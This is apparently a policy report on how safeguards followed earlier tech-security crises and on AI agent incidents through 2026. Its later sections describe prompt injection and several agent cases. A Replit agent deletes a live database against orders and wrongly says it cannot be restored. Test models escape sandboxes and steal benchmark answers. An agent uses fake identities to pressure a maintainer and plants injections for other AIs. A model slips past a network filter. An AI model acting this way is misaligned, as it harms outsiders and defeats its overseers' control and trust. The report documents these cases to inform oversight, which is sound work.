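Most of the safeguards that lasted in the five cases were default settings, statutes or conditions of sale, which stay in place until somebody acts to remove them. Whether a crisis led to such a safeguard depended more on whether somebody already had the power to impose one than on how much harm was done. Five famous cases are too few to establish this, but researchers have studied the aftermath of many other disasters, financial crises and data breaches.

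### The five cases side by side

| | Windows worms | Mirai | Router scandals | Jeep hack | Browser extensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first binding duty | No legal duty; new default after 3 years 1 month | 3 years 2 months (California) | 2 years 5 months (ASUS only) | 2 days (one recall); 7 years (whole industry) | No legal duty; store rule from 2014 |
| Adoption | Firewall on by default, automatic updates | Laws in California, Britain, Australia and the EU | Orders against two makers; Japanese rule and scans | Recall; UN Regulation 155 | Three major changes to Google's rules |
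| Enforcement | Built into Windows | British inspections, no penalties found in the first 23 months | Outside assessments; checks before sale in Japan | Approval before sale | Built into Chrome |
| Compliance | High where people installed the update | About three-quarters of devices tested in Britain broke a rule at first | Little public evidence | 98.6% of recalled vehicles dealt with; some old models withdrawn | Nearly complete for rules Chrome applies itself |
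| Effect on harm | Probably large for that type of worm | Unproven | Unproven | No known attacks to reduce | Fewer forced installations, but attackers moved to the store |
| Persistence | Yes, 22 years | Yes in California, too early elsewhere | Yes for the ASUS order and Japan's scans | Too early for Regulation 155 | Yes, 12 years for the store rule |

The legal duties took effect years after the events that drew public attention. California's SB-327 took effect 3 years and 2 months after the attack on Dyn, and Britain's PSTI Act took effect 7 years and 6 months after it. Regulation 155 first became compulsory in the EU 7 years after the Jeep story.

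Lawmakers gave manufacturers time to prepare, which accounted for 15 of the 38 months of delay in California, about 16 of the 90 in Britain and 25 of the 84 for Regulation 155. Even a legislature that passes a law in the week of a crisis may therefore leave buyers unprotected for another year or two.

These delays also make five years after a crisis a poor time to judge an industry-wide rule. In July 2020, five years after the Jeep hack, the recall was complete, but the UN forum had adopted Regulation 155 only the month before and it was not yet binding. In October 2021, five years after the Dyn attack, Britain still had no law on the security of connected devices.

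### Comparing cases in pairs

Pairs of cases that differ in one main respect can suggest which conditions mattered, although every pair here differs in other ways too.

Regulators had stronger powers over cars than over routers. Fiat Chrysler recalled the Jeep within two days of NHTSA's request, while the FTC took two years and five months to impose binding requirements on ASUS. But the recall may also have been faster because a hijacked car is more dangerous than a hijacked router and Fiat Chrysler already had a fix.

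A better comparison is between different countries' responses to the same hack. After the Jeep hack, the EU and Japan, which already approved cars before sale, adopted a binding rule. The United States did not, even though the hack was demonstrated there, which should have made a rule more likely. This strengthens the case that institutions matter, although European governments may also be more willing to regulate products.

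Legal power is still not enough if the regulator puts other products first, as Britain's OPSS seems to have done.

Unique passwords are easier to check than the safety of browser extensions. An inspector can compare the passwords on two cameras, but a reviewer has to work out what an extension might do after its next update. Password rules now bind manufacturers in several countries, whereas malicious extensions still get through Google's reviews after a decade of tighter rules. This comparison has a serious flaw, though, because any rule will look weaker against an opponent who studies it. A manufacturer that ships a shared password is usually careless, while a developer of a malicious extension is trying to fool the reviewer.

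Comparing rules within the British policy avoids that problem. Britain made the guideline on passwords, which is easy to check, compulsory but left the one on unneeded network services for later. Being easy to check does seem to help a rule pass, but it can also lead governments to favour whatever is easiest to check.

Having a proposal ready mattered less than Kingdon's theory suggests. Senators introduced the SPY Car Act on the day the Jeep story appeared, and it failed in three Congresses. Assemblymember Irwin introduced her password bill 15 months after the Dyn attack, and its central rule became law within nine months. The comparison is heavily confounded because only the SPY Car Act was federal, and the Jeep recall had made the problem look solved. Still, specialists already agreed on what to do about passwords, and that may have mattered more than having a bill ready.

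Microsoft and Google could both change software that people were already using, but their commercial motives differed. The worms hurt Microsoft's paying customers, whereas people rarely notice the harm from a malicious extension, so Google had less to gain. Google took almost seven years to retire Manifest V2, compared with the three years between Code Red and the Windows firewall.

Google's task was also harder. A firewall could block the worms without disrupting most of what people did on their computers, but a browser cannot remove the access that spyware uses without also breaking grammar checkers. When a simple remedy existed, as it did for forced installations in 2014, Google applied it to existing users immediately. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about motive.

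The amount of harm done was the weakest predictor of the response. The Jeep flaw has no known victims, yet it led to a recall and probably brought forward a binding rule. Malicious extensions reached far more people, but no special law followed. The Jeep demonstration let people picture their own car failing on a highway, and fear of such a severe, easily imagined harm seems to have mattered more than the damage done.

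AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that people used to argue for controls on a technology, contains similar mismatches. It rates the harm from the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island as too small to measure, but no new American nuclear plant began construction for decades. The cloning of Dolly the sheep harmed nobody and had little to do with crops, yet the list includes it among the events behind Europe's resistance to genetically modified food. COVID-19 killed millions of people and may have come from a laboratory, but policy on risky virus research hardly changed.

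These examples need some care because utilities had already cancelled many nuclear plants before the accident. The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed, so the pandemic is a poor argument for any particular rule. AI Impacts also says it researched some entries much less thoroughly than others.

### What faded

The safeguards that faded depended on repeated decisions or on the support of one administration. Microsoft's firewall default outlasted the company's policy of putting security before new features, which managers had to reapply whenever the two conflicted. Project Impact and the Cyber Safety Review Board each lost support when a new administration took office. SB-327 has needed no further support beyond enforcement since it took effect.

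Japan's scans for weak passwords are an exception. Their legal authority was due to expire after five years, but parliament renewed it. By then NICT had staff, a continuing task and results to show, which probably helped.

A rule is also more vulnerable to repeal if it keeps costing an industry money, as the history of finance shows. Once a camera maker has set up its factory to print a different password on each unit, it would save little by changing back, so it has little reason to lobby for repeal.

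### Financial rules after a crisis

Saka, Campos and colleagues (2019) tracked how much freedom governments in 94 countries gave banks and markets between 1973 and 2015. Governments generally tightened control immediately after a financial crisis. After about three years, countries that had suffered a banking crisis began to close the gap with the others, and after five or six years almost none of it remained. If device security followed this pattern, most safeguards would be gone by about the time of the persistence test.

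But these measures capture government control in general, not protection specifically. If a government took over a failing bank to rescue it and sold it four years later, the data would show control tightening and then loosening, even though nobody had repealed a safeguard. The full paper, *Financial Crises and Liberalization*, also could not confirm the pattern for the EU.

Dagher (2018), in *Regulatory Cycles*, looked more closely at laws and supervision in ten famous booms and busts. He concluded that rules made after a crisis "do not always survive the following boom". After the South Sea Bubble of 1720, for example, the British parliament passed the Bubble Act, which banned forming joint-stock companies without its approval. The Act lasted about a century, until intense lobbying led to its repeal at the height of the next bubble in 1825. Sweden's banking crisis of the 1990s fitted this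 pattern least well, and Dagher wonders whether stronger institutions explain the difference. He deliberately chose spectacular episodes, so they cannot show how often financial rules fail to last.

Limits on lending cost banks most when lending is most profitable, which gives a few rich companies a strong reason to fight them. Password rules, by contrast, never become much more expensive to obey. The EU's planned duty to provide security updates falls between the two because manufacturers will have to keep paying programmers to work on products they have already sold. It will therefore probably face more pressure than the password rules, and its survival would be more impressive.

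### Disasters and policy change

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) also tested whether worse disasters lead to more reform. It used reports in which 85 governments rated their own progress on 22 measures against disasters from 1 to 5. It compared each country's ratings for 2007–2011 with those for 2011–2015 to see whether they rose more where the earlier years had brought unusually many disasters, deaths or people affected, or unusually large economic losses.

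About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with more frequent or severe disasters did not report more of it. If anything, they tended to report slightly less. The result held after the researchers allowed for national income, the type of disaster and each country's starting score. This fits the weak connection between harm and response in the five technology cases.

This evidence is weaker than the number of countries suggests, because governments may rate themselves too generously. The study also covers only a few years after each disaster, so it would miss a law that took seven years, like the rules for cars. The average also hides large differences between countries. Chile and Japan are both rich, and both had disaster deaths well above their long-term level. Chile's rating rose by 0.85 points while Japan's barely moved, though Japan may have had less room to improve.

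Birkland argues that a disaster is more likely to change policy if it gets media attention and matters to a large part of the public, and if advocacy groups and usable ideas already exist. Disaster prevention in the United States has had ideas but few organised supporters. Birkland reports that from 1988 to mid-1996, the government's main grants for preventing damage came to less than 2 percent of its spending on general disaster relief. He cites a later study that found each dollar spent on prevention brought four dollars in benefits.

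Politicians get more credit for sending quick relief than for preventing damage. Preventing botnet attacks also earns little credit, since the victims are scattered across many countries and rarely know which product was responsible. This may be one reason officials and standards bodies, rather than organised victims, did so much of the work on device security.

### International agreements after warning shots

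The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, examined when shocking events lead to international agreements. It found agreements more likely when a suitable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main countries' interests align, and a solution is available.

Its best example is nuclear safety. Three Mile Island led to reforms in the United States but no treaty, because the harm stayed inside the country. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe, governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months. They could do this because both sides in the Cold War already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had the experts and lawyers to draft the texts.

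The ozone treaty shows that governments can agree on safeguards more easily when a solution is available. Scientists warned in 1974 that common industrial gases could damage the ozone layer, but the chemical industry delayed regulation for a decade. The threat became urgent in 1985, when scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. By then the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable alternatives, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. COVID-19 did far more harm than Chernobyl, but the resulting pandemic agreement took more than three years to negotiate, lacks direct enforcement powers and does not include the United States.

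Institutions and affordable remedies also mattered in the technology cases, so the newsletter's conclusions are plausible. But it covers only four main cases, chosen partly because people often cite them, and its five overlapping conditions make it easy to explain each result afterwards. It also focuses on whether governments reached an agreement, which is weak evidence of whether the agreement changed anyone's conduct. The author accepts that the conditions are a rough guide and cannot be used to predict outcomes.

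The 2011 accident at Fukushima received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan. This may be because political will was weak, or because the treaties made after Chernobyl had already filled the most obvious gaps.

The nuclear industry's history also shows that a later crisis can spread a safeguard created after an earlier one. After Three Mile Island, American power companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants. After Chernobyl, the industry copied it internationally. American data breach laws spread in a similar way, but much faster.

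### Breach-notification laws

A breach-notification law requires an organisation to tell people when someone has stolen or improperly obtained their personal information. California passed the first such law in the United States in 2002. Luck played a large part in how it came about. Joe Simitian, one of its sponsors, called the legislative process "far more random, dramatic, and idiosyncratic" than a flow chart could show.

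The law's importance became clear in early 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint revealed that it had given people's information to the wrong recipients. The breach affected 163,000 people, but ChoicePoint at first notified only the 35,000 in California, which was still the only state with such a law. Within days, legislators in Georgia had a bill modelled on California's, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005).

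By that December, legislators in 35 states had introduced data security bills and 22 states had passed them, according to *Data Security*, Stevens's 2006 report to Congress. In Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015), an expert at the association of state legislatures said that ChoicePoint had spurred a number of the new laws. By 2018, all fifty states had such a law.

This is much better evidence for the value of a ready proposal than the technology cases provide. Other states could copy a law that was already working, and most of them did, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2005) noted. California's law was also widely credited with forcing ChoicePoint to disclose the breach, so the law had helped to create the crisis that led other states to copy it.

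The laws' effect on harm is much less impressive. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that they reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. The paper uses complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 to compare the change in states that adopted a law with the change over the same period in states without one. It attributes the difference to the law, assuming that complaints would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

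The estimate is fragile. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that a 2008 draft put the reduction at only about 2 percent. A later draft put it at 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent, and found that stricter laws worked no better than weaker ones.

The figure also covers complaints about identity theft of every kind, because the FTC data that Romanosky and colleagues used in that later draft did not separate out cases caused by breaches. If breaches cause at most 35 percent of cases, a 6.1 percent fall in all complaints would require a fall of at least 17 percent in those caused by breaches. That is a lot to expect from a notification letter, given that fewer than 10 percent of those affected by the ChoicePoint breach used the free credit monitoring on offer.

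The laws could also work by making companies fear that customers will leave. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested this in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* using Home Depot, an American retailer that lost the details of 56 million payment cards in 2014. They compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main competitor, with 114 that were farther away. If customers had wanted to punish Home Depot, the stores near a Lowe's should have lost more sales. They found no sign of this over the following weeks, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of more than 10 percent in either direction. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that publicity alone will make companies invest in security.

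Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used about twenty years of FTC data to estimate the effects of particular provisions, comparing each state that adopted one with a weighted mix of other states. The basic duty to notify consumers reduced reports of identity theft by roughly 3 to 5 percent. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well reduced them by about 10 percent, and so did extending the law to encrypted data. Forcing companies to disclose breaches they considered low-risk increased identity theft reports by about 5 percent.

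That increase may be partly because more warnings led people to report more theft. Testing many provisions also makes it more likely that some will appear to work by chance. But the result for regulators makes sense, because a regulator can investigate a company and recover money for its customers, while most people who receive a letter can do little more than watch their accounts.

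## Security incidents involving AI agents and the responses so far

By December 2026, AI agents had deleted a customer's data and broken into the systems of outside companies. The most serious known break-ins happened while AI developers were testing their models' hacking skills, with some protections deliberately switched off. Incidents involving consumer products were smaller and had more familiar causes, such as excessive access and malicious add-ons. New laws require developers to report some AI incidents, but their definitions leave out most of these cases.

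### How prompt injection works

An AI agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Other software turns some of that output into actions, such as opening a web page or sending an e-mail. The user's request, the developer's standing instructions and any page or message the agent opens all reach the model as text. The model is trained to follow instructions, but it has no fully reliable way to tell whose instructions it should follow. Anyone whose text the agent reads can therefore try to direct it.

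Suppose Maria gives an agent access to her e-mail and calendar and asks it to enter this week's appointments. One e-mail, a florist's newsletter, ends with an instruction for AI assistants to add "Buy tulips" to the calendar on Friday. The agent enters both Maria's dentist appointment and the florist's reminder. The florist did not need her password, because Maria had already given the agent access to her calendar.

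A reminder about tulips is harmless, but the same weakness could be serious in an agent that can send messages or spend money. The most dangerous agents can read text from strangers, see private information and send information to other people. Removing any one of these abilities limits the damage. If Maria's agent cannot send anything, no newsletter can make it forward her private e-mails, but it also cannot answer her e-mails.

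Prompt injection resembles the command injection attacks on routers, but it is harder to fix. Programmers can make a router treat its input strictly as data, whereas people often want an agent to act on what it reads. If a friend writes that dinner has moved to eight o'clock, the user probably wants the agent to change their calendar.

Developers train models to ignore suspicious instructions, filter what the models read, and make agents ask users before taking important steps. These measures help, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Even a low failure rate matters when many people use the same product. If a million agents read a page with a hidden instruction that works on 1 percent of them, 10,000 will follow it. Confirmation requests also help less once users have approved so many that they stop reading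 them.

### Incidents in consumer products

The best-known early accident, which involved no attacker, happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose service writes and runs programs for its customers. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. The agent had full control of the database, and the written instruction was the only safeguard against deletion.

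Replit's chief executive apologised and said the service would automatically keep live databases separate from development databases. This is a good fix because it removes the agent's access instead of relying on the agent to follow instructions, and it also protects customers who never heard of the incident.

AI browsers have a weakness closer to the one in the example of Maria's calendar. Their agents can read pages and click on things, including on sites where the user is logged in. In August 2025 the browser maker Brave showed that someone could take over the agent in Comet, a rival browser from the AI company Perplexity, by hiding instructions in a comment on a public website. The user only had to ask for a summary of the page. In Brave's demonstration, the agent then took a one-time login code from the user's e-mail and posted it publicly.

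Perplexity released a fix, which Brave said was incomplete. Brave had a commercial reason to criticise a competitor, but it demonstrated the flaw publicly. No victims are known. When OpenAI released its own browser two months later, it let people run the agent without access to their logged-in accounts. This option removes much of the danger, but only for people who choose it, and a logged-out agent cannot do many of the tasks people want it for.

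OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers, had a problem with malicious add-ons much like that of browser extensions. Many users connected the agent to their e-mail and files, and they shared add-ons called skills through a public site. In February 2026 Koi Security checked 2,857 skills and found that 341, about 12 percent, were malicious. Most belonged to a single campaign that tried to trick people into installing software that steals passwords. Koi did not establish how many people were tricked.

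The OpenClaw project has begun scanning skills for malware by default on its own site and has stopped brand-new accounts from publishing them. But a skill can consist largely of written instructions, which may look harmless to a program that searches for malicious code, and a criminal can wait until an account is old enough to publish.

Security incidents involving AI agents can be serious because an agent on a personal computer can learn a lot from its surroundings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran OpenClaw in a sealed environment and tried to hide who was running it. AISI reported in April 2026 that the agent still named the Institute and identified one of its human operators.

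### Break-ins during tests

Developers and AISI measure how well models can hack, partly to judge whether releasing them is safe. In a typical test, an agent must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. Testers switch off the filters that normally block hacking so that they measure only the model's ability. They rely instead on a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems.

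OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 its models escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but the models could install software through an intermediary server. They found an unknown flaw in that server and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then went into Hugging Face's live database and took the answers to the test they had been given. Hugging Face's staff and its own agents detected the intrusion and stopped it.

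Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. The company also found that its training might have accidentally encouraged the behaviour. In one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 old test transcripts and found three similar incidents, in which Claude had entered real outside systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had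 connected it to the internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

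In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also attempted prompt injection by leaving instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert.

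Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), compared with one of 35 (3 percent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere. The testers had removed protections that customers get, and some prompts mistakenly made the task look impossible by permitted means. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

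AISI accepted much of the blame. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no system for watching the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began. Staff then stopped everything within about an hour.

AISI now requires its teams to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. It is also adding live monitoring and checks to confirm that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. AISI (2026) argued in October that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

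The research behind that follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), supports this view. The researchers recreated the test in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An agent that can state a rule correctly may therefore still break it. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but other companies' models gave similar results.

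Newer models do not reliably behave better. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted this kind of attack in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in by pausing some of its own training, a sacrifice that makes the response more credible than an apology. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause covered the latest models intended for release, and the company also kept its largest planned run on hold.

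OpenAI began to require monitoring when its stronger models used tools during training and testing. If staff could not rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of an alert, they were supposed to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

These measures did not prevent another incident about a month later. On 20 September a research model found a gap in the filter on its network traffic and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually.

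Contacting a chatbot is much less serious than breaking into a company, but the same failed shutdown could have mattered a great deal in a worse incident. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. In October, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training had restarted after the company tightened security and barred internet access.

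During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any such training run of an advanced model. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-backed argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing the framework.

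In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, says OpenAI now trains models without internet access and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects a connection. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. This would be much faster than two and a half hours. But the September shutdown was also supposed to be automatic, so a surprise test by outsiders would be better evidence than the stated time.

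### Who has to keep the fixes

| Incident | Known harm | Main fix | Status of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database deleted, later restored | Separate live and development databases | Default at Replit |
| Comet browser, August 2025 | None known | Patches to the browser | No shared default among AI browsers |
| OpenClaw skills, February 2026 | Password-stealing add-ons, number of victims unknown | Malware scans | Default on the project's site |
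| AISI test, July 2026 | None found | Internet access needs a justification; live monitoring | AISI's internal rule |
| OpenAI research model, September 2026 | None reported | No internet access in training; faster halt | OpenAI's internal rule |

These fixes apply only to the organizations that adopted them. Replit gives its customers separate databases, but a rival service can still let its agent delete live data. AISI and OpenAI can also relax their own rules when a test becomes inconvenient or a deadline approaches.

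California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and allows the state to fine them if they do not follow it. OpenAI says its *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses its obligations under the law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework includes sections on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents.

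A company can still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. If OpenAI wrote its ban on internet access during training into its framework, it could still drop the ban, but it would have to do so publicly.

### What developers must report

SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the EU's AI Act has its own reporting rules.

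| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Originally August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 or later |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Developers of similar models | Providers of AI systems in listed high-risk uses |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents | The same, by California's definition | Serious incidents |
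| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations limits the state laws to the largest models, which only a few companies can afford to train. The definitions limit them much further. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the laws and list the four kinds of event that count as a critical safety incident in California:

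- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law reserves this term for risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
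- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if the developer was running a test designed to produce that behaviour.

Only the last of these covers an event that has not yet hurt anyone. The final version of the RAISE Act adopts the same definition. An earlier version tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

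The EU requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report when a system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. They have two days to report infrastructure disruption, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report the rest. The requirement generally doesn't cover near misses.

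Since August 2025, the AI Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds more specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

### Which incidents the laws would have covered

The state laws do not cover the three cases in consumer products, because nobody died or was injured and no model deceived its developer in a way that showed a catastrophic risk. The EU's high-risk rules would not normally cover a coding assistant or a browser either.

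The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act might fit incidents involving AI agents better. If criminals used a prompt injection flaw in an AI browser today, the browser's maker might have to warn the authorities within 24 hours. Lawyers could still dispute whether a general weakness of language models counts as a flaw in one product.

The Hugging Face break-in is a closer case. The models got around OpenAI's controls, but exploiting a flaw in a server may not count as deceiving the developer. OpenAI could also argue that a hacking test was designed to produce hacking. The five-day deadline in the EU's code seems to fit best, although it is unclear how the rules apply to an experimental model that a company never planned to release.

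AISI's incident fits California's definition especially poorly. Mythos 5 used deception against a software maintainer rather than Anthropic, and AISI, which ran the test, was not the model's developer. AISI nevertheless published its findings a week after the alert, sooner than SB 53 would have required.

The September incident at OpenAI is the closest match to the clause on evading controls. The model found a way past a restriction and, as far as is publicly known, this did not happen during a test of that behaviour. But finding a gap in a filter may not count as deception. Someone would also have to judge whether the event showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the answer, would do so first.

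Companies have voluntarily disclosed some incidents involving AI agents, but not always quickly. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics in June 2026, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records.

California's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, and Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August. A duty to search test records regularly would have helped more in that case than a shorter deadline.

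### Near misses and missing records

Many industries record near misses to learn what might go wrong before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for doing this in AI. Some public databases accept near misses, but the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident by the harm it causes. Any comparison of the two sets of records would partly reflect this difference in definitions.

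Even counting incidents is difficult. AISI's test could count as one incident, as ten if each run is counted, or as 19 if each action is counted, and AISI says the actions clustered into a few connected behaviours. If one company reports every action and another reports every test, the more open company will look more dangerous. Regulators would need a common counting rule before they could tell whether incidents are becoming more frequent.

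The evidence is also often scattered. In AISI's case, the Institute had the record of what the agent did, Anthropic had made the model, and GitHub, where the agent posted its code, had the accounts. None of them could easily see the whole incident alone. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. They argue that a reporting system also needs to accept information from users and outside researchers.

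Regulators also disagree about what a report should contain. The European Commission's draft form requires relatively little information about causes at first and leaves the details for a final report. It identifies a system by information such as its serial number and software version. The OECD asks how people were using the system, how independently it acted and whether several systems were involved. Those questions suit agents better, since one agent in AISI's test built on what another had left behind. But a long form could discourage companies from reporting minor events, which provide most of the information in a near-miss system.

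Before these incidents, Ortega (2025) had proposed a broader duty in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Before releasing an advanced system, developers would write a case for why it does not threaten national security. They would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in that case. For example, a developer that had claimed its model could not get out of a sandbox would have to report an escape even if nobody was harmed.

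Ortega's plan would also go beyond reporting by letting a government agency investigate the cause of an incident and require every relevant developer to improve its protections, much as American aviation authorities can after a crash. As written, the proposal covers only systems that a company has released to the public, so it would not have applied to an internal research model, though Ortega notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too.

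### Standards, investigations and bills

The United States has started work on standards for AI agents, but none of it binds developers yet. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative that includes agents' security and how they prove their identity to other systems. Identity matters because a website often cannot tell whether a request comes from a person or that person's agent, so it cannot give the agent narrower access.

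The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into AI companies. Its power to act against deception, which it used against ASUS, fits cases where the maker of an AI browser exaggerates the browser's protections. It fits a break-in at a laboratory less well, because the victim is another business that never relied on the developer's advertising. Several of the agent incidents also have no known victim, the same problem that weakened the Commission's case against D-Link.

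So far, Congress has produced only investigations and proposals. TechSpot reports that the Hugging Face break-in prompted a Senate investigation. The bipartisan bill of November 2026 would create a permanent cyber and AI review board to examine such incidents. The board could compare the failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI and recommend protections for all of them, but its recommendations would bind developers only if Congress or a regulator made them compulsory.

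## How far the earlier cases apply to AI agents

Before the break-ins of 2026, writers on AI risk were arguing about whether limited incidents would lead to serious regulation. Much of their argument concerns systems far more powerful than today's agents. The earlier cases of worms, cameras and extensions involved ordinary products with flaws, so they are much less relevant to that part of the debate than to the rest.

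### The debate over warning shots

The hopeful view is that a limited disaster will lead to safeguards that years of argument have not produced. Politicians struggle to justify imposing costs to prevent harm that may never occur, but justifying them is easier after an incident. The Jeep recall and the spread of breach-notification laws after ChoicePoint show that this can happen.

*The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) argues that an AI crisis usually won't produce lasting safeguards. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. In the paper's imagined example, an AI system that runs intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause,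 many people have stopped following the story, and some of those who accept the findings start debating end-of-life care instead.

Elmore thinks an incident works as a warning only if people already know that such an event would mean AI is dangerous, recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. Campaigners therefore have to do the same persuading whether or not a disaster comes.

The earlier cases partly support the idea that safeguards depend on public understanding. The Jeep hack was easy to understand because a reporter was in the car and the researchers could explain exactly what they had done. But California could pass its password rule without many residents understanding Mirai, because specialists already agreed on the remedy and it cost manufacturers little. Public understanding probably matters much more for an AI pause, which would cost some very rich companies a great deal.

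A near miss is also easy to dismiss. The writer Gwern, quoted in a comment under Elmore's post, points out that by definition nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so people can always conclude that the danger was exaggerated. The company patches the fault, and everyone gets used to the next incident. People could take the Hugging Face break-in as a serious warning because the models' escape was alarming, or dismiss it because Hugging Face stopped them.

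Even an incident that everyone takes seriously may not lead to useful action. It has to happen while governments can still act on the problem, and suddenly enough that people don't gradually get used to it. People must also connect it to AI, and want to restrict the dangerous practice rather than buy more AI for protection. Many plausible incidents would fail to meet at least one of these conditions. If AI helped someone create a dangerous virus, investigators might never prove AI's role. Its role might be easier to establish if it helped criminals shut down a power grid, but the obvious response would be to buy AI to defend power grids.

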